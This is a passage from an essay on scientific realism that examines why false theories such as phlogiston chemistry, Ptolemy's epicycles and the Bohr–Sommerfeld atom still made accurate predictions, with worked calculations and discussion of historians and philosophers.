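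The discovery of the water did not settle the argument. Priestley switched to Cavendish's new theory, in which inflammable air is water combined with phlogiston. On that view, the calx takes up the phlogiston and leaves the water behind. This explanation was fitted to the result afterwards, but Chang points out that Lavoisier's account of water was too. Lavoisier had expected hydrogen to burn to an acid, and had tried several times to find that acid.

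### Why metals gain weight

A hundred grams of lead heated in air can become about 108 grams of calx. Chemists knew before Stahl that some metals gain weight this way, and in 1772 the French chemist Guyton de Morveau showed that metals generally do. This gain is hard to reconcile with phlogiston theory, which held that a metal loses phlogiston when it turns into calx.

One of Stahl's explanations for why a calx is heavier than the metal it comes from was that the calx is denser, although Robert Boyle had already known that calxes are less dense than metals. In 1764 Jean-Pierre Chardenon proposed that phlogiston is naturally light and makes any body that contains it lighter. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in gravity would oppose Chardenon. Guyton proposed that phlogiston was merely lighter than air, but this worked no better. The German chemist Friedrich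 Gren revived the idea of natural lightness in the 1780s and gave it up in 1790, after a physicist objected.

Most leading phlogiston theorists more sensibly accepted that a metal absorbs something from the air as it forms a calx, and held that it loses phlogiston at the same time. This fit the measured weights but weakened the case for phlogiston. As Blumenthal and Ladyman explain, the main evidence for phlogiston had been that some substance passes between bodies when a metal forms or decays. Chemists could now collect and weigh a substance other than phlogiston that did this.

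### One word for several substances

Since nobody had been able to isolate phlogiston, chemists could disagree about what it was. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, in Sweden, thought it combined with part of the air to make heat, which escaped through the glass of his apparatus. Priestley at first described inflammable air as air loaded with phlogiston, whereas Stahl had said that air full of phlogiston puts fires out. When Priestley obtained oxygen by heating a calx of mercury, he named it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought things burned well in it due to how much phlogiston it could absorb.

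Even one author could use the word in several ways. Blumenthal and Ladyman went through the reactions in Cavendish's papers of 1784 and 1785 and found that adding phlogiston to a substance could amount to any of four things:

- removing oxygen;
- removing oxygen and adding water;
- removing both oxygen and water;
- removing water alone.

Chang, by contrast, sees no contradictions in Cavendish's mature theory. The reaction-by-reaction analysis is more convincing, because each of the four meanings sounds reasonable on its own and the contradictions appear only when one compares them.

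Kirwan gave phlogiston a fixed meaning by identifying it as hydrogen, which committed him to finding hydrogen in every metal. To explain what happened to this hydrogen, he also needed it to combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide under some conditions. In 1791 he admitted that he knew of no clear experiment in which this happened, and he abandoned the theory. Priestley kept adjusting his own version, and almost no experiment could have refuted it. Other chemists could make little use of it, and none of the leading phlogiston theorists adopted it.

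### What survived

Phlogiston theorists discovered or first described many of the common gases, and those discoveries lasted. The discoveries are not much of a problem for a scientific realist, because they hardly depended on phlogiston. Priestley used phlogiston throughout his account of oxygen, but he could have heated the same calx and collected the same gas without believing in phlogiston.

It is harder to explain why the theory grouped so many reactions correctly. Ladyman argues in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism* (2009) that the theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure, and that some of its central terms can even be regarded as referring to real things. He thinks the case fits structural realism, the view that the part of a successful theory we should believe is its structure. But according to the history he later wrote with Blumenthal,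 phlogiston theorists disagreed by the 1780s about what happens when a metal forms a calx, which limits how much structure he can claim the theory got right.

Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, makes a similar claim more precise, with a theorem about what a new theory must share with the old one it replaces. Suppose that a chemist sees a metal corrode in damp air and predicts that it will dissolve in hydrochloric acid. Watching metals in air gives no reason to expect anything about acid, so the chemist must be relying on a hidden property, in this case richness in phlogiston. The theorem has three main conditions:

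1. The old theory connects the hidden property to a different visible sign in each of several kinds of test.
2. The new theory makes the same predictions from one test to another, and needs hidden properties of its own to do it.
3. Neither theory can tell, from the nature of a substance alone, which test somebody will put it through.

The new theory therefore contains a property that, across the tests where the old theory succeeded, is present in exactly the metals that were supposed to be rich in phlogiston. This is because the property that links corrosion to reaction with acid in the new theory has to be present in the metals that react and absent from those that don't, and phlogiston-richness sorted the metals in the same way.

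Schurz matches richness in phlogiston to electropositivity, the tendency of atoms to give up electrons, and losing phlogiston to donating electrons to another atom. He finds no match for phlogiston itself, because the experiments never determined what it was. In his terms, the theory had the right "outer structure", meaning the relations between losing phlogiston and what chemists could observe, but the wrong "inner structure", because no special substance leaves the material. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) repeats the usual view that the word "phlogiston" refers to nothing, and Schurz's account is compatible with that view.

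The theorem has two limits. First, the match holds only where the old theory's predictions were correct, and some were not. Copper forms a calx when heated in air but does not dissolve in dilute hydrochloric acid, so the chemist's inference would fail there. Second, as Schurz acknowledges, the theorem alone shows only that if the new theory is true, the old one was partly true.

### Did chemistry lose anything by dropping phlogiston?

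Chang thinks chemists gave up on phlogiston too soon, and points to mistakes in the theory that replaced it. Lavoisier thought all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains none. He thought the heat of a fire comes from caloric stored in oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without oxygen gas. Scheele made chlorine by treating hydrochloric acid with a manganese mineral, and described it as the acid without its phlogiston. Lavoisier's followers said it was the acid with added oxygen. Scheele was closer, because chlorine is an element and the mineral does take hydrogen and electrons from the acid.

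Some chemists kept both theories. According to an essay from the SHiPS Resource Center, the Scottish geologist James Hutton accepted the French account of the weights but complained that it did not explain the light and heat of burning coal. He used phlogiston roughly as scientists now use the concept of energy. In a 2012 book, Chang argued that chemists should have kept developing phlogiston theory alongside Lavoisier's, and that they might then have made faster progress on energy and electricity.

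Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, agrees that chemists could rationally have kept phlogiston, though he thinks it was also rational to drop it. He doubts that keeping it would have brought the benefits Chang expects, because several prominent phlogiston theorists identified it with hydrogen. A chemist who thinks phlogiston is hydrogen has little reason to look for electrons. Blumenthal and Ladyman think this identification was less common, and say that only Kirwan defended it through the 1780s. But the water-and-phlogiston theory that Cavendish and Priestley preferred does not lead to electrons either.

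Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, objects that there was no single phlogiston system to keep. Stahl, the French chemists and the British chemists had different theories and methods, and Chang's predictions depend on choosing the version that looks best now. Kusch also argues that most chemists had good reasons to switch even if the experiments left room for doubt, because they could judge whose reports to trust. In 1793 the Berlin chemist Sigismund Hermbstädt heated calx of mercury, some of it supplied by his opponents, in front of more than a dozen witnesses. The oxygen he collected weighed as much as the calx had lost. Within months the resistance of the leading German phlogiston theorists was crumbling.

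### Was phlogiston the electron?

Reading the loss of phlogiston as the loss of electrons explains much of the theory's success. Burning, rusting, breathing and smelting all shift electrons from some atoms towards others. Chemists who treated these processes as one kind of transfer that can run in either direction were therefore likely to make good predictions, even if they were wrong about what was moving.

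The same reading also explains the failures, which a mere change of labels would not do. A metal gains weight because the oxygen that takes its electrons stays attached to it. The electrons do not leave the calx, so Stahl was wrong to think that something had escaped. Chemists who tried to collect phlogiston as a gas were bound to collect something else.

This does not mean that anyone in the eighteenth century was close to discovering electrons. In 1770 Priestley suggested that charcoal conducts electricity because of its phlogiston, but he also knew that water conducts, and according to a standard textbook, water had no affinity for phlogiston. In 1785 the Dutch scientist Martinus van Marum turned several calxes into metal with electrical discharges, and concluded that electricity either was phlogiston or contained it. Tiberius Cavallo replied that discharges could also turn metals into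 calxes. Kusch notes that van Marum, the leading expert on the subject, decided that same year that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better.

Modern readers notice these remarks because they know what chemists later discovered, but they interpret them differently. Habashi (2006), in *Polemic history phlogiston theory electron chem equation gibbs energy*, argues that phlogiston corresponds to the electron, disputing an earlier article that identified it with chemical potential, a measure of how readily a substance reacts.

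A chemist in the 1780s could not have used either translation, and agreement among experts would have been a bad guide to what would last. The historian Hermann Kopp wrote that phlogiston theorists of the period agreed only that something called phlogiston existed, which was the part that turned out to be false. The number of independent tests behind each claim would have been a better guide. Chemists could check in several ways whether a body was able to burn, form a calx or turn a calx back into metal, but they could not check what passed between the bodies. So even without knowing about electrons, they had good reason to trust the pattern of reactions more than any account of phlogiston itself.

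## Epicycles: accurate astronomy with the wrong arrangement of the planets

The astronomy of Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, lasted more than fourteen centuries, compared with less than one for phlogiston theory. Ptolemy thought the Earth stood still while the Sun, Moon, planets and stars moved around it, but his book, the *Almagest*, gave astronomers a good way to calculate where a planet would appear in the sky. Nobody improved on it much until Johannes Kepler in the early 1600s.

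The planets are hard to predict because they do not move steadily. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every 26 months it slows, moves westwards for two months or so, and then turns east again. Astronomers call this backward movement retrograde motion.

### Ptolemy's four devices

Ptolemy used four geometrical devices to reproduce the motion of a planet such as Mars:

- The **deferent** is a large circle around the Earth.
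- The **epicycle** is a smaller circle whose centre travels along the deferent, while the planet travels around the epicycle. On the side nearest the Earth the planet's two motions oppose each other, so it seems to go backwards.
- An **eccentric** deferent has its centre a little to one side of the Earth.
- The **equant** is a point on the far side of the deferent's centre from the Earth, and equally far from it. The centre of the epicycle speeds up and slows down so that, seen from the equant, it turns through equal angles in equal times.

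Earlier astronomers already had the first three. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, explain what each one added. If the Earth is at the centre of the deferent, all the backward loops are the same size and evenly spaced, but the real loops vary in both size and spacing. An eccentric deferent corrects the spacing but gets the widths wrong, by several degrees for Mars. The equant removes most of that error.

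### Why the epicycle works

One could get from the Earth to Mars by going from the Earth to the Sun and then from the Sun to Mars. Taking the same two steps in the opposite order leads to the same place, and Ptolemy's model of Mars in effect does this. The deferent supplies the step from the Sun to Mars, and the epicycle supplies the step from the Earth to the Sun. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 10* (2025) shows this with arrows. So the epicycle of an outer planet reproduces the Earth's motion around the Sun, which makes Mars appear to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it.

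The sizes agree too. Mars's orbit is 1.52 times as wide as the Earth's, so its epicycle should be 1/1.52, or 0.66, times as wide as its deferent. Ptolemy made it about two-thirds as wide. For Venus and Mercury, which are closer to the Sun than the Earth is, the epicycle corresponds to the planet's orbit and the deferent to the Earth's.

Ptolemy's system contained a clue to the correct arrangement. In his models of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet always points in nearly the same direction as the line from the Earth to the Sun. A stationary Earth doesn't explain why these directions match, but the match follows if all three epicycles are the Earth's orbit. Fitzpatrick (2010) points out in *Ptolemy's Model of the Solar System* that Ptolemy obscured the connection slightly by making the planets move around their epicycles at a constant speed. This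 tied them to the "mean Sun", an imaginary body that circles the Earth steadily and is usually a little ahead of or behind the real Sun.

When Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the center in 1543, he turned the epicycles back into the Earth's orbit and kept their constant speed. In August 1593 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe found Mars more than 4 degrees from its position in the Copernican tables and more than 5 degrees from its position in the Ptolemaic ones. Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, attributes these errors to the position that astronomers had given the Earth's orbit. Kepler, who had been Brahe's assistant, corrected this by giving the Earth an equant, a device Ptolemy had already used for other planets. This was Kepler's first big improvement, and it reduced the largest errors for Mars to about half a degree.

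### The equant compared with Kepler's ellipse

Kepler eventually found that each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at an off-centre point called a focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The equant comes very close to reproducing this motion. We can compare the two by putting the Sun where Ptolemy had the Earth and letting the planet itself travel around the deferent. If the radius of this circle is 1, the distance from its centre to the Sun is the eccentricity, *e*. The equant is the same distance from the centre on the opposite side, an arrangement astronomers call bisecting the eccentricity.

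1. Let *M* be the angle through which the planet has turned, as seen from the equant, since it was closest to the Sun. By the definition of the equant, *M* grows steadily.
2. Seen from the Sun, the planet has turned through a larger angle, *M* + *q*. The extra angle *q* is the angle at the planet between its lines to the Sun and to the equant.
3. The Sun is 2*e* from the equant, so its shortest distance from the line between the equant and the planet is 2*e* sin *M*. Therefore sin *q* = 2*e* sin *M* / *r*, where *r* is the planet's distance from the Sun.
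4. For small *e*, *r* is close to 1 − *e* cos *M*, and *q* is close to sin *q*. So *q* ≈ 2*e* sin *M* (1 + *e* cos *M*), which equals 2*e* sin *M* + *e*² sin 2*M*.

Fitzpatrick's *Model of Ptolemy* (2010) gets the same result from the exact formula. For the ellipse, Fitzpatrick gives

*q* ≈ 2*e* sin *M* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M*.

The first terms are identical, and the second terms differ by (1/4)*e*² sin 2*M*. This gap is largest at the octants (*M* = 45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees), where it equals *e*²/4. Mars has an eccentricity of 0.0934, so its gap is 0.0022 radians, or 7.5 arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes across. The first term, which the equant gets right, reaches 10.7 degrees, so the remaining error of an eighth of a degree is small by comparison.

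These formulas leave out smaller terms. An exact calculation gives a gap of about 9 arcminutes at the two octants nearer the Sun and a little over 6 at the other two.

Ptolemy's circles were so accurate because planetary orbits are nearly circular, but with the Sun noticeably off-centre. Mars's orbit is only 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long, but its centre is 9.3 per cent of its radius away from the Sun.

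### How Kepler found the error

Kepler thought Ptolemy's choice to bisect the eccentricity was arbitrary, so he worked out the position of the circle's centre from observations instead of assuming it. He used four oppositions, the moments when the Earth lies directly between the Sun and Mars, so that Mars has the same direction from both. He adjusted the model by trial and error until all four positions lay on one circle with its centre on the line from the Sun to the equant. He wrote that he had gone through the procedure at least seventy times.

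The result matched all twelve oppositions in his table to within 2 arcminutes, about the accuracy of Brahe's observations, but it got Mars's distances wrong. Because Mars's orbit is tilted, Mars appears further above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit when it is nearer to the Earth, as a pole looks taller from close up, so Kepler could use its apparent height to work out its distance. According to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026), these measurements put the Sun between 0.080 and 0.099 from the centre of the orbit, but his model required 0.113.

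If the Sun is at a distance *s* from the centre and the equant is still 2*e* from the Sun, the correction becomes 2*e* sin *M* + *es* sin 2*M*. To the accuracy of these formulas, this matches the ellipse when *s* is (5/4)*e*, which puts the centre 62.5 per cent of the way from the Sun to the equant. Kepler's model fitted well because he had placed the centre close to this point, at 61 per cent, by trial and error. Adjusting this one number almost eliminated the error in direction but made the distances wrong by about 2 per cent.

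Kepler then moved the centre back to the halfway point, which gave roughly the right distances. The directions were now wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, very close to the 7.5 calculated above. Ptolemy had claimed an accuracy of only 10 arcminutes, so he could not have noticed an error this small. Kepler trusted Brahe's observations too much to ignore it. *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, from Kepler's Discovery, quotes a translation in which he wrote that this one discrepancy "will have led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

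The error showed that something was wrong, but it was hard to tell what. Kepler concluded that the circle, the equant or both had to be false. The same kind of calculation for all four combinations shows why he had so much trouble:

| Orbit | Rule for the planet's speed | Second term of the correction | Largest error for Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Equant | *e*² sin 2*M* | 7.5 arcminutes |
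| Ellipse | Equant | *e*² sin 2*M* | 7.5 arcminutes |
| Circle | Equal areas | (3/2)*e*² sin 2*M* | 7.5 arcminutes, in the opposite direction |
| Ellipse | Equal areas | (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M* | none at this accuracy |

Replacing only the circle, or only the equant, would have left an error just as large. Kepler had to replace both.

Kepler was also lucky to be studying Mars. The same formula gives a gap of 2 arcminutes for Jupiter and 2.5 for Saturn, which Brahe's observations could barely have revealed. Fitzpatrick's *Kepler's Model of the Solar System* (2010) suggests that Kepler might have settled for a perfected version of Ptolemy's model if Brahe's data had been slightly worse or Mars's orbit slightly rounder. An error of an eighth of a degree was almost the only sign in the directions of Mars that the rules of planetary motion were wrong. Kepler could use it only because he knew how accurate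 Brahe's data were and refused to adjust the error away.

### Enough circles can fit almost anything

Kepler reduced the error in direction by adjusting a single number. Someone who can add circles has far more freedom. In *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), Hanson proved that a finite number of epicycles can follow almost any repeating path as closely as anyone likes, and he drew triangular and square orbits.

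The proof treats a point in the plane as a complex number, which is a way of writing its two coordinates as one quantity. Steady motion around a circle then has the form *a*e^(i*kt*), where *t* is time, *k* sets the speed and direction, and *a* sets the size of the circle and the starting point. (The upright e here is the constant 2.718, not the eccentricity.) Putting another epicycle on top of the last one simply adds another term:

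*z*(*t*) = *a*₁e^(i*k*₁*t*) + *a*₂e^(i*k*₂*t*) + … + *a*ₙe^(i*k*ₙ*t*).

Mathematicians call a sum of this kind a Fourier series when all the speeds are whole-number multiples of one basic speed. By a standard theorem, such a sum can approximate any continuous repeating path of finite length as closely as desired. A square, for example, can be built from a circle of radius 1, an epicycle of radius 1/9 that turns backwards three times as fast as the first circle, another of radius 1/25 that turns forwards five times as fast as the first, and so on. Three circles give a rough square, and each further circle sharpens the corners.

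A good fit is weak evidence for the circles if astronomers can add as many as they need. They could have fitted a square orbit equally well, so the fit does not depend on anything particular about how planets move. Díez and colleagues imagine an ancient astronomer called "Ptourier", who believes that a force in the form of a Fourier series drives each planet. Ptourier could predict the planets' positions very accurately, but that would be no reason to believe in the force. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a neural network's activations as sums of directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers face a related problem if they judge the dictionary by how closely these sums match the activations.

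Kepler's correspondent David Fabricius told him that a set of circles could match the observations as well as an ellipse. Gingerich adds that several other ovals would also have fitted. Kepler chose the ellipse because its focus coincided with the Sun, which made it easier to imagine a physical cause for the motion. His physics was badly wrong, since he had no concept of inertia, but he was right to look for something besides a good fit.

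### Did astronomers keep adding epicycles?

Hanson's proof shows that astronomers could have kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system as its errors grew, but they didn't. According to a popular story, they did so until the system became too complex to keep. Fitzpatrick counts only 12 circles in Ptolemy's models of the Sun and the five known planets. Ptolemy's model of Mars has about seven adjustable numbers: the eccentricity and its direction, the relative size of the epicycle, two speeds and two starting positions. The equant adds none, because its position follows from the eccentricity.

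Later astronomers did add some circles, but usually for philosophical reasons. Many disliked the equant because it broke the ancient rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly around the centres of their circles. Duke writes in *The equant in India redux* that several Arabic astronomers, and later Copernicus, altered it to fit Aristotle's philosophy more closely, without significantly improving it. Copernicus replaced it with a small extra epicycle. Fitzpatrick's *Model of Copernicus* (2010) shows that this epicycle gives the same correction as the equant, 2*e* sin *M* + *e*² sin 2*M*, so it has the same error of 7.5 arcminutes for Mars.

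Ptolemy's model was accurate mainly because his two circles for each planet correspond to two real motions, the planet's and the Earth's. This explains his accuracy better than the model's flexibility does.

### Did Ptolemy think the circles were real?

Díez and colleagues argue that Ptolemy meant his circles to describe what was in the sky, though some historians have held that ancient astronomers regarded them only as a device for calculating. In a later book, the *Planetary Hypotheses*, Ptolemy assumed that nature leaves no empty space, so the greatest distance of each planet had to equal the least distance of the next one out. This makes sense only if the circles take up room. He also checked the Moon's changing distance in his model against observations of the Moon's position from the Earth.

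That lunar model predicted directions fairly well but made the Moon's distance vary by a factor of about two each month. If that were true, the Moon would sometimes look twice as wide as at other times, and it visibly does not. Carman gives Ptolemy's distance to the Sun as 1,210 Earth radii, which is about a twentieth of the true distance. Ptolemy's success with directions did not justify trusting everything else in his models.

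### Did the system make novel predictions?

Ptolemy built his model of Mars to fit the planet's known path, so its prediction of that path was not novel. But Carman and Díez argue in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* (2015) that his system successfully predicted several other things, using assumptions that later astronomers gave up.

Ptolemy's model correctly predicts when Mars looks brightest. The shape of Mars's path would allow the planet to turn either way around its epicycle, and Ptolemy chose the direction that matched its changes of speed. With that direction, Mars comes closest to the Earth in the middle of its backward motion, so it should look brightest then. Carman and Díez argue from the historical record that Ptolemy had not used brightness to build the model.

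In their later paper with Recio, they add that Mars should be brighter at some oppositions than at others, because the deferent is off-centre. They say that Ptolemy cannot have used this difference because only a telescope can reveal it. But it is easy to see with the naked eye, since Mars is more than four times as bright at its nearest oppositions as at its most distant ones. The prediction may still be novel, but the case for that depends on historical evidence about whether Ptolemy used the difference.

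If Carman and Díez are right about the record, selective realists have to find something true in Ptolemy's system that produced its success. Díez and colleagues think they cannot. Kepler's theory keeps the speed and size of Mars's epicycle, but as properties of the Earth's orbit, so the same numbers describe a different object. It also keeps the changing relative positions of Mars, the Sun and the Earth. Díez and colleagues dismiss these because they think observations already imply them, so any later theory that fits the observations must keep them.

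But observed directions do not imply distances. Kepler's first model of Mars had nearly perfect directions and the wrong distances. So a realist can reply that Ptolemy went beyond the data he started from and correctly described how the distance between the Earth and Mars changes. With an epicycle two-thirds the size of the deferent, and ignoring the smaller effect of the eccentricity, Mars is five times as far away at its furthest as at its nearest. Copernicus's system gives the same ratio. The brightness prediction depends only on this ratio and is the same whether the Earth moves or stands still, so by Alai's test the stationary Earth was not essential to the prediction. This reply explains Ptolemy's success without requiring much luck, though it does not show that his picture of the heavens was right.

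### What lasted

Astronomers kept the planets' average speeds and the relative sizes of their circles almost unchanged, but interpreted them differently. Ptolemy had only the ratio between the sizes of each planet's circles, and nothing in the observations connected one planet's circles to another's. Copernicus took every outer planet's epicycle to be the Earth's orbit, so the same ratios gave the relative sizes of the outer planets' orbits.

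The observations lasted as well. Brahe believed that the Earth stood still and that the Sun carried the other planets around it, but his measurements were still good enough for Kepler to show from them that the orbits are ellipses. The planetary tables did not last, because Kepler published better ones in 1627. But astronomers kept making tables in much the same way, starting from steady motion and listing corrections to it.

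Ptolemy's *Almagest* also includes a table of chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. The chord of an angle is twice the radius times the sine of half the angle, so this was in effect a table of sines. It was useful for any problem involving triangles, regardless of which bodies orbit which.

Scientists still describe complicated motions by adding up simple periodic ones, as Ptolemy did. In the 1870s William Thomson designed a machine that predicted the tides by adding the motions of several rotating wheels.

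## The Bohr atom: correct spectra from impossible orbits

Ptolemy's circles worked largely because they corresponded to real motions. In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had at least as much success with orbits that do not exist. He modeled the atom as a tiny solar system, with electrons circling a nucleus, and used the model to correctly calculate the frequencies of the light hydrogen gives off. In the quantum mechanics that replaced Bohr's theory, electrons do not circle the nucleus.

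Glowing hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a simple formula for the visible lines. In modern form it is

*ν* = *R*(1/2² − 1/*n*²), with *n* = 3, 4, 5, …,

where *ν* is the frequency and *R*, the Rydberg constant, is 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Nobody could explain the formula or the number.

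In 1911 Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom consists of a small, heavy nucleus surrounded by electrons. According to the electrodynamics of the time, such an atom would collapse, because a circling electron would give off light continuously, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus.

### Deriving the hydrogen spectrum

In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* (1913), Bohr dealt with the collapse by simply assuming that it does not happen. His two main assumptions were:

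- An atom has certain "stationary states" in which it gives off no light. Ordinary mechanics describes the electron's motion within a stationary state, but not its jump from one state to another.
- When the electron jumps to a state of lower energy, the atom gives off light of a single frequency *ν*, and *hν* equals the energy lost. Here *h* is Planck's constant, which Max Planck had introduced in 1900 to explain the light from hot bodies.

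Bohr also needed a rule to pick out the stationary states. In its simplest version, the electron's angular momentum (its mass times its speed times the radius of its circle) must be a whole number *n* times *h*/2π. The energies then follow in a few lines, for an electron of mass *m* and charge *e*, in units where the nucleus attracts it with a force *e*²/*r*²:

1. To keep the electron in a circle of radius *r* at speed *v*, the attraction must satisfy *mv*²/*r* = *e*²/*r*². The electron's total energy is then −*e*²/2*r*.
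2. The rule for stationary states says that *mvr* = *nh*/2π.
3. Combining the two gives *r* = *n*²*h*²/(4π²*me*²), so the energy is *E* = −2π²*me*⁴/(*n*²*h*²).
4. A jump from state *n*₁ to a lower state *n*₂ therefore gives off light of frequency

*ν* = (2π²*me*⁴/*h*³)(1/*n*₂² − 1/*n*₁²).

With *n*₂ = 2, this is Balmer's formula, and the expression in front is the Rydberg constant. Using the best values he had for *e*, *m* and *h*, Bohr calculated the constant as 3.1 × 10¹⁵, 6 per cent below the measured value. He attributed the difference to errors in measuring *e*, *m* and *h*, and he was right, because their modern values give 3.290 × 10¹⁵. The theory also gave roughly the right size for the atom, about a hundred-millionth of a centimetre across.

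The formula covered more than Balmer's lines. Friedrich Paschen had already observed some of the lines for *n*₂ = 3. Bohr expected further series for *n*₂ = 1, 4 and 5, which he believed nobody had seen, and experimenters had identified all three by 1924. He could also explain why astronomers saw 33 of Balmer's lines in some stars while laboratory tubes showed only 12. The width of the orbit grows as *n*², so an atom in the 33rd state is about a thousand times as wide as one in the lowest state and has room to form only in a very thin gas.

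### The test on ionised helium

In 1896 Williamina Fleming of the Harvard College Observatory measured a series of unfamiliar lines in photographs of the spectrum of the star ζ Puppis. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (McEachern and Friedrich, 2024) traces the discovery to her logbook, although the lines are named after the observatory's director, Edward Pickering. Pickering attributed them first to an unknown element and then to hydrogen. In 1912 the British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced them in the laboratory, in tubes containing both hydrogen and helium.

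Bohr's formula had no place for these lines in hydrogen, so he assigned them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. Such an atom has a single electron, like hydrogen, but its nucleus has twice the charge. This makes every energy four times as large, and the series in ζ Puppis becomes

*ν* = 4*R*(1/4² − 1/*n*²) = *R*(1/2² − 1/(*n*/2)²).

When *n* is even, this matches one of Balmer's lines, which explains why astronomers had attributed the lines to hydrogen. Evan Evans then produced the lines in Rutherford's Manchester laboratory, using helium so pure that he saw no trace of the ordinary hydrogen lines.

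Fowler was still not satisfied. If Bohr was right, the constant for helium should be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen, but the measurements gave about 4.0016. Bohr replied in *Nature* in October 1913, in *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen*, that he had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy. In fact the nucleus moves slightly too, because it and the electron circle their common centre of mass. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass *m* by *mM*/(*m* + *M*), where *M* is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the ratio becomes

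4 × (1 + 1/1,836)/(1 + 1/7,294) = 4.00163.

Fowler accepted the correction. In his 1915 paper *On the Quantum Theory of Radiation and the Structure of the Atom*, Bohr reported that Fowler's measurements gave 4 × 1.000408, which is also 4.00163.

Bohr had nothing to adjust in his correction for the moving nucleus, because physicists already had estimates of the masses. *The isotope effect* (2011) reports that the philosopher Imre Lakatos called Bohr's reassignment of the lines to helium a "monster-adjustment", which suggests that Bohr was explaining away an awkward fact. The correction also led to a new prediction, that the helium lines with even *n* should lie close to the hydrogen lines without coinciding with them. The gap should be about 0.27 nanometres for the red hydrogen line, which has a wavelength of 656 nanometres. *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)* (Kragh,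 2010) describes how Evans, who had said that the absence of these lines would prove the theory wrong, looked for them in 1914 and found them where Bohr expected.

When Albert Einstein heard about the helium result, he exclaimed, "The theory of Bohr must then be right." He was inferring truth from success, as scientific realists do, and he was only partly correct. The one specific conclusion he drew, that the frequency of the light does not depend on how often the electron circles the nucleus, was true and is still part of physics.

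### Did Bohr need the orbits?

Bohr could get the Rydberg constant from much less than a full set of orbits. Later in the 1913 paper Bohr described another route, which goes roughly like this:

1. Take Balmer's formula as given, with *R* unknown. If *hν* is the energy lost in a jump, the energies of the states must be −*hR*/*n*².
2. For a very large number *N*, a jump from state *N* to state *N* − 1 gives off light of frequency close to 2*R*/*N*³.
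3. An electron so far from the nucleus should behave as ordinary physics says, and give off light at the frequency with which it circles. Mechanics gives this frequency as √2(*hR*)^(3/2)/(π*e*²√*m* *N*³).
4. Setting the two frequencies equal gives *R* = 2π²*me*⁴/*h*³, as before.

This argument uses only extremely large orbits, where quantum mechanics agrees closely with ordinary mechanics. By Alai's test, then, the small orbits were not essential to the value of *R*. They were not essential to the helium lines either, if the energies of ionised helium follow the same 1/*n*² pattern.

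Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, accepts this kind of explanation but points out that it soon became insufficient. By 1915 physicists could derive the energies from elliptical orbits without assuming Balmer's formula, and a year later they used such orbits to predict a result for which no formula existed.

### Sommerfeld's fine structure

Many hydrogen lines are actually groups of lines very close together. Physicists had known about this splitting, called fine structure, since 1887. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld explained it by making two changes to Bohr's theory.

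He first let the electron move in ellipses, and added a second whole number, *k*, to fix the angular momentum. By itself this changed nothing, because all ellipses of the same length have the same energy. He then took account of relativity, which makes an electron harder to accelerate as it speeds up. This matters most in narrow ellipses, where the electron passes close to the nucleus at high speed. The ellipse slowly turns, and its energy comes to depend slightly on *k*:

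*E* = *mc*²/√(1 + *α*²/(*n* − *k* + √(*k*² − *α*²))²) − *mc*².

Here *c* is the speed of light and *α*, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137. Because *α* is small, the formula is very close to

*E* ≈ −(*hR*/*n*²)[1 + (*α*²/*n*²)(*n*/*k* − 3/4)].

For *n* = 2, *k* can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by *hRα*²/16, about one part in 40,000 of the energy carried by hydrogen's red light. In ionised helium the difference is 16 times as large, which makes it much easier to measure. Most physicists thought Paschen's measurements of it settled the matter in Sommerfeld's favour.

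In 1928 the British physicist Paul Dirac found an equation that combined quantum mechanics with relativity. It has no orbits, and it implies that the electron has spin, a built-in angular momentum of half of *h*/2π. Textbooks usually say that the interaction between this spin and the electron's motion causes the fine structure. Sommerfeld derived his formula without knowing about spin, which physicists proposed only in 1925. Yet Dirac's equation gives exactly the same energies as Sommerfeld's formula. Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, notes that Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle, while Erwin Schrödinger considered it a lucky accident of calculation.

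### Luck or shared structure?

Most physicists who have discussed the puzzle think that Sommerfeld left out both the electron's wave behaviour and its spin, and that the effects of these two omissions cancel. An equation that Schrödinger tried before Dirac provides a check, because it combines waves with relativity but leaves out spin. *The Dirac equation* (2025) explains that Schrödinger got Sommerfeld's formula with half-integers in place of the whole number *k*, and that the result did not fit the measurements. Dirac's theory, which includes spin, gives whole numbers again. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) identifies Sommerfeld's *k* with *j* + 1/2, where *j* measures the electron's total angular momentum, including its spin.

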